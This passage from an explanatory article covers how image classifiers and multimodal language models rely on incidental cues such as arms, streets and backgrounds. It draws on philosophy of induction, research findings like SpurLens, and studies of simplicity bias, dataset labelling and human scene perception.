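Buckner connects this problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that emeralds will be green after time $t$ and the prediction that they will be blue, yet everyone predicts green. The mention of a time doesn't disqualify "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would define "green" as grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have always used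 it.

W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped human perception to notice similarities that helped people's ancestors survive, so the groupings that seem natural, or "natural kinds", have a record of success. This gives people some reason to trust them, but not to trust only them. Quine expected a maturing science to gradually replace the everyday sense of similarity with whatever predicts best. Buckner points out that a follower of Quine should then be open to features that only a network can detect, if they lead to better predictions. The drawback is that people might get accurate predictions without feeling that they understand them.

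Likewise, if every training photograph of a dumbbell shows an arm, the labels fit "bar with weights" and "bar with weights and an arm" equally well. People choose the first without noticing the choice. Quine's account suggests this might come naturally because people handle objects and have to recognise them after putting them down.

However, the arm differs from the patterns in the relabelling experiment. It was in front of the camera, so it isn't an artefact. Anyone can see it, and no imperceptible change to a photograph will remove it, although such a change might affect how a network responds to it. It also predicts the label. The objection to the arm therefore can't be that it is unreal, invisible or uninformative.

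The objection depends on what the label is for. Buckner suggests testing scientific features by asking what happens when somebody intervenes, and the same test works here. The dumbbell is still a dumbbell after the athlete lets go, but not after somebody removes the bar and weights. A program that searches photos for people exercising could reasonably use the arm as evidence, but one that looks for dumbbells on a shop's shelves could not.

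## Fire hydrants without streets: the same reliance in multimodal language models

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, and its user can't tell it what a label should cover. A multimodal language model takes a picture and a question, so a user can ask whether there is a dumbbell and add that an athlete alone doesn't count. In the usual design, a vision encoder processes the picture, and a language model uses the encoder's output and the question to write an answer. Since the language model has also learned from a great deal of text about what objects are, one might expect it to depend less on what usually surrounds them.

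Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What's Not There*, found the same reliance in multimodal language models. Llama-3.2, an open model from Meta, recognised fire hydrants in 96 percent of street scenes but in only 83 percent of unusual settings such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. The paper was first posted in March 2025, and the figures below come from a revised version that includes a model from 2026.

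### Letting a language model propose the cues

Their method, SpurLens, starts from a collection of pictures whose labels record which objects are present. For each target object, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists objects and background elements that often appear with the target. Further questions to GPT-4 remove any that are part of the target or hard to see.
2. An object detector searches every picture for each proposed cue. The detector's highest confidence becomes the picture's score for that cue.
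3. The program ranks the pictures by score and takes the 50 or 100 at each end.
4. The tested model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the target is in each picture.
5. The program compares the share of "yes" answers at the two ends and keeps the cue with the largest difference.

The paper describes the method as free of human supervision, but for the main results the researchers looked through the rankings and discarded cues the detector had handled badly.

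If $C$ is the set of pictures with the target and $S$ the set with the cue, the two differences are

$$\text{recognition gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid C \cap S) - P(\text{yes} \mid C \setminus S)$$

$$\text{false-detection gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid S \setminus C) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{neither})$$

The recognition gap and the false-detection gap quantify the results of the removal test and the cue-only test, respectively. Llama-3.2 has a recognition gap of 13 points for fire hydrants.

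### Missed objects and false detections

The researchers used the 100 ImageNet classes from Spurious ImageNet and nearly all of the 80 categories in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of "yes" answers with the cue and then without it, averaged over classes.

| Model | Object present, ImageNet | Object present, COCO | Object absent, ImageNet | Object absent, COCO |
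|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.4 / 91.7 | 95.3 / 80.1 | 12.1 / 0.5 | 13.5 / 1.8 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 97.0 / 83.3 | 96.9 / 86.4 | 18.8 / 1.9 | 6.8 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 90.6 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 93.0 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 21.8 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 / 83.8 | 88.0 / 67.6 | 5.2 / 0.2 | 11.2 / 1.4 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had the largest recognition gap on COCO, where its recognition rate fell from 88.0 percent with the cues to 67.6 percent without them. On the ImageNet pictures, its false detections rose from 0.2 percent without the cues to 5.2 percent with them. That is a 26-fold increase, though the exact factor is uncertain because 0.2 is rounded. On COCO, false detections rose eightfold.

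Qwen-3.5-9B, from February 2026, does not consistently improve on the older Qwen2-VL. Both of its gaps are smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO but larger on ImageNet. Its false detections on ImageNet rose about tenfold. The paper's text reports a rise of at least 18-fold for every model, perhaps because the researchers wrote it before adding Qwen-3.5-9B.

The recognition gaps look larger than they are because SpurLens keeps only the cue with the largest gap. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of a class whatever else is in the picture. The difference between two random groups of 50 pictures then has a standard deviation of

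$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} = 0.06$$

or 6 points, and the largest of 16 such differences averages about 11 points. Hosseini and colleagues checked for this by ranking the pictures at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, random rankings gave 10.6 points, compared with 20.4 for the real cues. On ImageNet the difference was smaller, at 8.3 against 11.9 for GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 against 6.7 for Qwen2-VL. The cues do better than chance, but much of a reported gap can arise without them. The paper gives no random figures for Qwen-3.5-9B.

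Pictures with and without a cue can also differ in other ways, such as the size of the object. GPT-4o-mini's largest gap on COCO was 67.2 points, between keyboards with and without a wrist rest. A photograph in which a detector can find a wrist rest is probably a close-up of a desk, so the keyboard is large too, while in the other pictures the keyboard may be small and at the back of an office.

Chance matters less for false detections, because the rates without the cue are so low. But each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a picture labelled as something else may still contain the target. The strongest cue for "academic gown" was a diploma, and many pictures of graduates with diplomas show gowns. For "pole" it was a street, and most streets have poles. These two targets and "graduation cap" account for about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's average false-detection gap on ImageNet, and many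 of those answers may be correct.

A simpler test avoids this problem. Neuhaus and colleagues had checked that none of their 75 photographs per class shows the object, and Hosseini's group asked four of the models the same yes-or-no questions about them. GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered "yes" for 3.2 percent of these photographs, compared with 0.3 percent of random ones. The open models wrongly answered "yes" for 9.5 to 12.5 percent, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 percent of random ones. This is good evidence that the cues cause false detections, because nobody chose the photographs for their effect on these models. The models also made the mistake much less often than the ImageNet classifiers, at least two of which had mislabelled every one of these photographs. The comparison isn't quite fair to the classifiers, because they must always pick one of 1,000 classes and can't answer "no".

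False detections also occur without a yes-or-no question. When asked only to describe COCO pictures in detail, Qwen2-VL mentioned the absent object in 8.8 percent of pictures with the cue and 1.4 percent of those without it.

### The dumbbell class

The appendices give separate results for "dumbbell", with gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Strongest cue for recognition | Recognition gap | Strongest cue for false detection | False-detection gap |
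|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | kettlebell | 6.0 | weight plate | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | yoga block | 6.0 | weight plate | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | fitness tracker | 12.7 | weight plate | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | floor tiles | 8.0 | weight plate | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | yoga block | 6.0 | weight plate | 2.0 |

These gaps are weak evidence of reliance. With 50 photographs in each group, a gap of 6.0 points amounts to three photographs and a gap of 2.0 to one. Random rankings gave average recognition gaps of 5.0 to 9.4 points on the same 100 classes, depending on the model, so only Llama's gap of 12.7 stands out at all. Some detections counted as false may also be correct, since there could well be a dumbbell in a room where loose weight plates were photographed.

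None of the strongest cues is an arm or an athlete. SpurLens reports only the strongest cue for each model, so GPT-4 may never have proposed a person, or a person may have had a smaller effect. The simpler test included the 75 photographs of athletes, but the paper doesn't give a separate result for them. It is therefore unclear whether these models see dumbbells in the hands of athletes who aren't holding any.

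### Where the reliance comes from

The false detections could come from the vision encoder, if it mixes up the street and the hydrant, or from the language model, if it has learned that streets have hydrants. To test the encoder alone, Hosseini and colleagues used HardImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong cues. They averaged the encoder's output for each picture and trained a simple classifier to recognise each class from the average. The classifiers had an average recognition gap of about 6 points, close to the full model's.

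The encoder's output is therefore enough to produce the bias, but it may not explain the full model's errors. Across the 15 classes, the classifiers' gaps correlated only weakly with the full model's (0.25, where 1 is a perfect match). The classifiers were also trained on photographs in which the cues accompany the objects, so they could have learned some of the reliance themselves.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted the parts of each picture that showed the object, then gave the rest to the encoder. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2 percent of the HardImageNet pictures with the strongest cue and 37.2 percent of those with the weakest. Both figures may be so high because a picture with missing pieces is unlike anything in the training data. The 13-point difference between them is better evidence that the surroundings matter. Qwen2-VL also answered "yes" for 6.6 percent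 of completely black pictures, where the answer could only have come from the question.

### Warning the model

A model that can follow instructions might only need to be told to ignore the surroundings. Hosseini's group tried this with Qwen2-VL, measuring recognition on HardImageNet and false detections on the photographs from Spurious ImageNet. The table shows the results.

| Instruction | Recognised without the cue | False detections with the cue |
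|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 91.9% | 9.5% |
| Majority vote over three wordings | 92.4% | 8.6% |
| Look for key details and beware of the background | 89.3% | 16.4% |
| Describe the picture first, then answer | 82.3% | 4.0% |
| Ignore this cue (naming the strongest one) | 88.9% | 4.8% |

The general warning increased false detections. Describing the picture first more than halved them, but the model then missed more objects that were there. Even naming the strongest cue, which a user wouldn't normally know, somewhat reduced recognition along with false detections. Only the majority vote slightly improved both recognition and the false detection rate.

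Warnings helped more in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with 11,225 multiple-choice picture questions that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, had answered wrongly. In one, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. GPT-4o classified 1,717 of its errors as the result of misleading cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. An image generator then produced new pictures for each question, ten with the cue and ten without. The researchers kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

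On the generated pictures with the cue, OpenAI's o3 answered 50.3 percent of questions correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.2 percent, while guessing would give 40.7 percent. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored 85.1 and 76.7 percent. The cue may not explain the whole difference, because the 124 questions may be harder for other reasons. When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe any misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the generated pictures rose from 42.9 to 58.1 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about two points. Unlike a hydrant question, these questions always have a correct option, so a model can't improve simply by saying "no" more often.

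### Animals with an extra leg

Multimodal models make a related mistake that ordinary classifiers had little opportunity to make, because it involves facts learned from text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 well-known animals, then asked five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2.12 percent of the time on average, and usually gave the number of legs the animal normally has.

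The researchers made similar changes to logos, flags and game boards, such as adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and also tested optical illusions and patterned grids. Across all seven kinds of picture, the models averaged 17.05 percent accuracy, and 75.7 percent of their answers were the expected but wrong one. They made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 percent, so some of the altered pictures are hard for people too.

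This error is knowledge-driven, meaning that the model recognises a familiar object and answers with a fact about it that the picture contradicts. Counting only two weights on a dumbbell with a third in the middle of the bar would be another knowledge-driven error. In a cue-driven error, something else in the picture changes the model's answer about whether an object is there, as when a model reports a dumbbell that isn't there because the picture shows an athlete. An experimenter can test for cue-driven errors by changing the surroundings and leaving the object alone, but testing for knowledge-driven errors requires changing the object itself.

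The models' vision encoders do register the extra leg. A simple classifier trained on the encoders' output counted legs with 95.26 percent accuracy, which suggests that the information is lost or overridden later. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) also suggests that counting isn't the obstacle. Two small Qwen models scored 0 percent on the altered animals but close to the maximum on an unbiased version of the animal counting test. After training on simple computer-drawn animals, they got 22 to 35 percent of the altered ones right, with smaller and less consistent gains on other objects.

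The two kinds of error can combine. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 17.05 to 38.14 percent and expected answers fell from 75.7 to 35.12 percent, so the surroundings apparently help trigger the remembered fact. Only about half of the lost expected answers became correct, and the rest became other wrong numbers. For flags and boards, removing the background also meant redrawing much of the object, so the surroundings may not account for the whole change.

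The patterned grids come closest to isolating the influence of the picture itself. The researchers invented them, so the models couldn't have read about them. One cell in each grid broke the pattern, and the models counted the shapes in that cell correctly only 22.44 percent of the time. In 43.45 percent of their answers, they gave the number that the neighbouring cells implied.

### Tests of newer models

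Newer models still make errors driven by prior knowledge. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) compares models' accuracy on original pictures and on pictures edited to contradict expectations.

| Model | Is it there? Original | Is it there? Edited | Counting, original | Counting, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 57.7% | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.8% | 62.3% | 84.1% | 19.5% |
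| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.6% | 31.9% | 88.3% | 14.8% |

Most wrong answers on edited pictures were the expected ones. However, the effect did not appear for GPT-5 on pictures from industry, where it scored higher on the edited versions (85.1 percent) than on the originals (72.6 percent).

All three models date from 2025. *CounterCount* (2026) also uses counting to test whether models report the usual number of parts, such as ears or wheels, or the number in the picture. Such tests measure errors caused by a model's prior knowledge and can't show whether it also depends on streets to find hydrants.

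Evidence on cue-driven errors is thinner. Apart from Qwen-3.5-9B, the revised SpurLens paper tests a model from the GPT-5 series, but only for recognition on HardImageNet. That model's gaps ranged from 2.0 points for seat belts with and without a headrest to 22.7 for a gymnast's horizontal bar with and without a foam pit. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (August 2026) describes a case in which a high-capacity model reported an object that fit the scene but wasn't there, while Gemini 3 Flash and other models correctly answered "no". One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. No published study appears to measure both gaps for any of the leading models released in 2026, and the figures for GPT-4o-mini are too old to represent them.

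## Why training favours these features

The seven cases so far involve very different cues, and researchers tested them in different ways.

| Case | Kind of cue | Can people see it? | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's dumbbells | Person (an arm) | Yes | Neither test, only generated pictures |
| Athletes without dumbbells | Person | Yes | Cue-only test |
| Cows on beaches, objects on borrowed backgrounds | Background | Yes | Both tests |
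| Wolves and huskies | Background (snow) | Yes | Both, on a classifier built to fail |
| X-ray markers, copyright tags, camera traces | Mark | Some of them | Both for the copyright tag, swapped markers for X-rays |
| Relabelled photographs | Imperceptible pattern | No | Neither, but training on the pattern with wrong labels |
| Fire hydrants in streets | Background or nearby object | Yes | Both tests |

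Wherever researchers could examine the training pictures, the cue tended to appear with the label, though for different reasons. Streets have hydrants and people lift dumbbells, but a hospital's metal token has nothing to do with the lungs. The reason doesn't affect training on labelled pictures, because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the labels.

### The arm as sensible evidence

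An invented example shows why a network that learns perfectly from its training pictures would still use the arm. Suppose half the pictures are labelled "dumbbell" and half "other". An arm appears in 90 percent of the dumbbell pictures and 10 percent of the others. The network detects a dumbbell's shape in 80 percent of the dumbbell pictures, missing some that are small or half hidden, and mistakenly detects one in 2 percent of the others.

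If the two cues are independent within each class, their evidence adds up as log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{dumbbell}\mid\text{arm, shape})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{arm, shape})}=\log\frac{P(\text{arm}\mid\text{dumbbell})}{P(\text{arm}\mid\text{other})}+\log\frac{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{dumbbell})}{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{other})}$$

An arm contributes $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$, and a missing arm contributes −2.20. A detected shape contributes $\log(0.8/0.02)=3.69$, and an undetected shape contributes $\log(0.2/0.98)=-1.59$. The last column of the table gives the correct probabilities for a new set of pictures in which arms are equally common in both classes, so an arm is not evidence for either class.

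| Picture | Log-odds | Probability of "dumbbell" in training | Correct probability in the new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and shape | 5.89 | 99.7% | 98% |
| Shape without an arm | 1.49 | 82% | 98% |
| Arm, no shape detected | 0.61 | 65% | 17% |
| Neither | −3.79 | 2% | 17% |

A rule that answers "dumbbell" if it finds either an arm or the dumbbell's shape has the lowest average cross-entropy loss on the training pictures of any rule based on these two cues. It is right 93 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for a rule that uses only the shape. But if arms appear in half the pictures of each class, its accuracy falls to about 70 percent, while the shape rule's stays at 89 percent.

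As with the blurred cow, the arm matters this much only because the evidence from the object is weak. If the network detected the shape in 99.9 percent of dumbbell pictures and 0.1 percent of others, an arm without the shape would give a probability of a dumbbell below 1 percent. Real networks often rely on incidental cues more than this calculation justifies.

### When the simplest cue wins

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other. One class always showed a zero and a car, the other a one and a truck. Four standard networks learned to separate the classes perfectly, using only the digit. Shuffling the digits among the test pictures left the networks' scores unrelated to the class. Shuffling the photographs had no effect, although a network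 trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks 95.4 percent of the time.

This result doesn't yet show a departure from the log-odds rule, because the digit predicted the label perfectly and the photograph added no information about the label on pictures of the same kind. Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence. The researchers replaced the pictures with lists of numbers, each a separate cue. One number could separate the two classes with a single threshold, but with only 95 percent accuracy. Each of the others allowed 100 percent accuracy, but required six thresholds because the classes alternated in seven bands. The networks used only the simple number and reached about 94 to 95 percent on test data. When the researchers removed that number, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100 percent, so the simple cue had made them less accurate even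 on data like their training data.

Researchers call this preference simplicity bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because nobody has a general definition of a feature. An arm is not obviously "simpler" than a bar with two weights in the way that one threshold is simpler than six. The bias does not limit what networks can represent. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the photographs in the digit task.

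Training may favour these features partly because each step changes a final-layer weight in proportion to the error in the predicted probability. Suppose the network learns the arm first and already gives a photograph of a lifted dumbbell a probability of 0.95. The error is then 0.05, so the weight for the dumbbell's shape grows only a tenth as fast as it would at a probability of 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues write that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Dumbbells without arms still produce large errors that increase the shape's weight, so even a few of them can matter.

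This mechanism requires the network to learn the incidental cue early. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) found that the part of the score due to spurious features settled much faster than the part due to core features, and proved that this happens in a simplified network under certain conditions.

The algorithm that adjusts the weights also affects which features a model learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, with Muon, a newer one that learns different features at a more even rate. The training pictures contained digits and a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and standard training relied on it more than Muon did. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because standard training's preference for the dominant feature then favoured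 the pixel.

### Predictive cues and available cues

A cue can be easy for a model to use because it is simple, large or repeated across the picture. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease of use "availability" and distinguish it from "predictivity", the share of cases in which a cue indicates the correct label.

They made artificial data with two cues. The core cue was right 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut was at most as reliable but up to many times stronger in the input. They then compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. If $R$ measures how much more closely a classifier's answers follow the shortcut than the core cue, the bias is

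$$\text{shortcut bias}=R_{\text{network}}-R_{\text{optimal}}$$

When the two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on that cue even if it was less predictive. In one example, the bias was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the statistics justify. Deeper networks had a larger bias, and purely linear networks had very little.

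Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let $a_i$ be the strength of cue $i$ in the input, and let $\mu_i$ be its predictivity expressed as a distance, so that the cue is right with probability $\Phi(\mu_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 if

$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2$$

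A core cue that is right 90 percent of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 80 percent of the time has a $\mu$ of 0.84. At equal strength, the network favours the core cue. If the shortcut is twice as strong, the product of its strength and $\mu$ is 1.68, and the network favours the shortcut. For a linear network, the same analysis gives no difference in sensitivity, whatever the strengths. The derivation uses several approximations, including a simplified formula for the hidden layer, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

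In pictures, the most obvious form of availability is area. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each shape's colour partly predicted the class. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was somewhat more predictive. By this reasoning, a lawn behind a cow or a weightlifter holding a dumbbell has an advantage simply because it fills more of the picture.

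They found the same excess with the birds and backgrounds of WaterBirds. The bird indicated the label 99 percent of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background must be more available than the bird. Alone, this argument is nearly circular, because it infers availability from the excess that availability is supposed to explain. But they also changed availability directly, by enlarging the bird or by removing parts of the background or its colour. Each change improved accuracy on birds with the wrong background.

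Predictivity and availability may be harder to separate in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's availability, measured during training, rose with its correlation with the label. A cue that often appears with an object may therefore be both better evidence for that object and quicker for the network to learn.

### Why more pictures may not help

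A complicated feature can become worth learning once there are enough pictures. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For $N$ pictures, the learner picks the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost:

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per picture caused by its imperfect predictions. In an invented example, a rule based on the arm takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.3 bits per picture, while a rule based on the dumbbell's shape takes 1,000 bits and adds 0.1. The arm rule uses fewer bits in total until there are $900/0.2=4{,}500$ pictures, when the shape rule's saving of 0.2 bits per picture makes up for its 900 extra bits of description.

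The researchers tested this by training networks on different numbers of pictures of handwritten digits with an unreliable colour cue. They also tested a watermark cue that was complicated to learn but very predictive. Across their settings, the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the points at which the networks changed the feature they mainly used. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually.

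More pictures reduced reliance on colour because the digit was the better predictor. When the cue was a watermark, networks relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data but switched to the watermark once they had enough pictures to learn its many patterns. Collecting more pictures of the same kind therefore helps only if the object predicts the label better than the cue does. More X-rays from a hospital may just help a network learn the traces of each scanner.

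### Data or architecture

Simplicity bias is a property of networks and their training, while the correlation between arms and dumbbells is a property of the pictures. To find out which accounts for more of the differences in reliance, one can compare many models on the same classes. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, the researchers did this for the 357 ImageNet classes with known spurious features. They sorted each class's photographs by how strongly its cues appeared, using the neurons of a robust network that people had labelled as spurious. If $r_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for photograph $x$, the score for class $c$ is

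$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_c|}\sum_{i\in \mathcal{S}_c}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_c$ is the set of spurious neurons for class $c$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron $i$'s activation within that class. A photograph in which two such neurons are 2 and 1 standard deviations above average gets a score of 1.5. The highest-ranked photographs for "otter" show otters in water, and the lowest-ranked show otters on land.

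All 89 models were less accurate on the ten validation photographs with the weakest cues than on the ten with the strongest, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. The variance of this gap was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models, and the models mostly had the same weak classes. The researchers conclude that a model's training data matters far more than how it is trained. Neuhaus and colleagues concluded much the same from their own photographs.

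The comparison only partly supports this explanation. The study covered a wide range of models, but nearly all of them learned from ImageNet, so the training data varied very little. Every model was also tested on the same 20 photographs per class. If the ten otters on land happen to be blurred, every model will have a large gap for otters, whatever it learned about water. The results do show that changing the architecture alone doesn't remove the gaps. CLIP models, which learned from other data, did better on photographs with weak cues than the general trend would predict, which also suggests that training data matters.

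A study that varies the training data gives more direct evidence. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-type models trained on 24 datasets. In one task, models had to recognise blonde hair, with the person's gender as a misleading cue. In another, they had to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, could mislead them. The researchers recorded each model's accuracy on the group of pictures it did worst on. The table shows how strongly three properties of the models correlated with this accuracy, where 1 would mean a perfect match in rank.

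| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | Hair, worst group | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches the picture is divided into | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but no better at resisting two misleading cues at once. The amount of training data still mattered a good deal, and its quality seemed to matter too. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7 percent accuracy on the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this difference to filtering alone, which is too strong because the models trained on the two sets were also of different kinds. Model design still had some effect in their controlled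 comparisons, where dividing pictures into coarser patches lowered worst-group accuracy on cars by 6.8 points.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) also found that a cue's effect depends partly on the model. Altering a cue such as the background changed the measured gender bias more when the cue was strongly associated with gender, but the correlation was only 0.31. Some models were very sensitive to the background, while others were barely affected. The data determine which cues are worth learning, and a network's design and training influence how heavily it uses them.

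### Small objects near the edge

Vision models rely on an object's surroundings more for some classes than for others. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi studied 15 classes, including "ski", "snorkel", "volleyball" and "space bar", for which all five of a robust network's most important neurons responded to something other than the object. People outlined the objects, and the researchers then removed them by greying out the object, greying out the whole box around it, or covering the box with neighbouring scenery. With every method, a vision transformer still named the missing object more than half the time, several times as often as for 20 more typical classes.

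The objects in these 15 classes are smaller and further from the centre than typical ImageNet objects. Cropping test pictures to a central square, as is usual, sometimes removes the object completely. The space bar, for example, is a plain strip below dozens of more detailed keys. But size can't be the whole explanation. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central, and for these classes Moayeri and colleagues suspect that dense leaves and the uniform green of the field are very easy to recognise.

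Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, looked for the same pattern across all ImageNet classes. They erased the objects, filled the holes with plausible scenery and checked how often a network still gave the original label. The network did so more often for classes with small, off-centre objects, but the correlation was weak. Classes differ in many other ways, so they also changed object size and position directly. They cut out the box around each object, resized it and pasted it onto either its own filled-in background or a random one. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 76.1 percent on ordinary pictures.

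| Object's share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

For centred objects, a random background lowered accuracy by 19 points when the object filled a quarter of the picture and by 30 points when it filled a sixteenth. Moving the object to a corner had much less effect. Some of the loss may come from the pasted box, whose edges stand out more against unfamiliar scenery. Still, the larger drop for smaller objects fits the log-odds example, in which the surroundings have more influence when the evidence from the object is weak.

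### Photographers, search engines and labels

Photographers create many of the correlations by choosing what to photograph and when. Most dumbbells spend most of the day on a rack, where few people think of photographing them. Suppose that a dumbbell is in somebody's hand 5 percent of the time and that people are 100 times as likely to take a picture then. The share of dumbbell photographs that show a hand is

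$$\frac{0.05\times100}{0.05\times100+0.95\times1}\approx 84\%$$

Viewpoint works in a similar way. In *Hard ImageNet*, the howler monkey photographs with the strongest cues all show the animal from below, against trees and sky. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so a network trains on few images with objects in corners.

ImageNet's labelling process then turned these habits into a training signal. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query gave each picture its proposed label before anyone had looked at it. The workers who checked the picture saw only that label and didn't know the other classes.

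Tsipras and colleagues had new workers name every object in 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Of these, 2,156 contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes, and in 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that differed from the label. Networks nevertheless predicted the official label far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, a picture of a soldier in a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, may be labelled "pickelhaube" although the uniform is more prominent. Uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but the helmet seldom appears in pictures labelled "military uniform". A network can therefore score well by treating a uniform with this helmet as a sign of the label "pickelhaube", even if a person would name the uniform.

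Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) later reported a higher count in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and found that 33.3 percent had more than one valid label. They judged about 12 percent of the original labels wrong, including those on pictures that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The organisers had found only five errors in 1,500 pictures. The new team probably found so many more because it compared similar classes side by side and redefined some of them.

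Connecting every object in a picture with its one label can even make models worse at recognising the labelled object. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, the body of a car was a cue for "car wheel", but models were 54.2 points less accurate on wheel photographs where this cue was strong than on those where it was weak, because a car body is better evidence for one of ImageNet's car classes. Of the spurious features in that study, 63.8 percent were core features of another class.

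Volkov and colleagues also tested models on pictures containing little besides one object, which they made by cutting out every labelled object. Networks trained on ImageNet labels lost up to 33 points of accuracy, compared with about 16 for Gemma 4, a multimodal language model. Much of that loss may come from tiny objects that the networks never had to name in the full picture. In a fairer comparison using only the largest object in each picture, the ImageNet-trained networks lost about 9 to 11 points and Gemma 4 lost 5.6, although Gemma 4 was less accurate on the full pictures.

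## How people use context, shape and texture

People use an object's surroundings too. The same ambiguous shape can look like a hairdryer in one scene and a drill in another, and people recognise most objects faster and more accurately where they expect to find them. People and classifiers differ in which cues they can learn, and people also know more about an object than its name.

### A fire hydrant in the kitchen

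Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, used line drawings to test how surroundings affected 96 students' ability to detect objects. Each student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to look at a second place. A dot then marked one spot, and the student said whether the named object had been there. Some marked objects were where they belonged. Others broke up to three of five rules by floating in the air, letting the background show through, being unlikely in that scene, being in the wrong position or being the wrong size.

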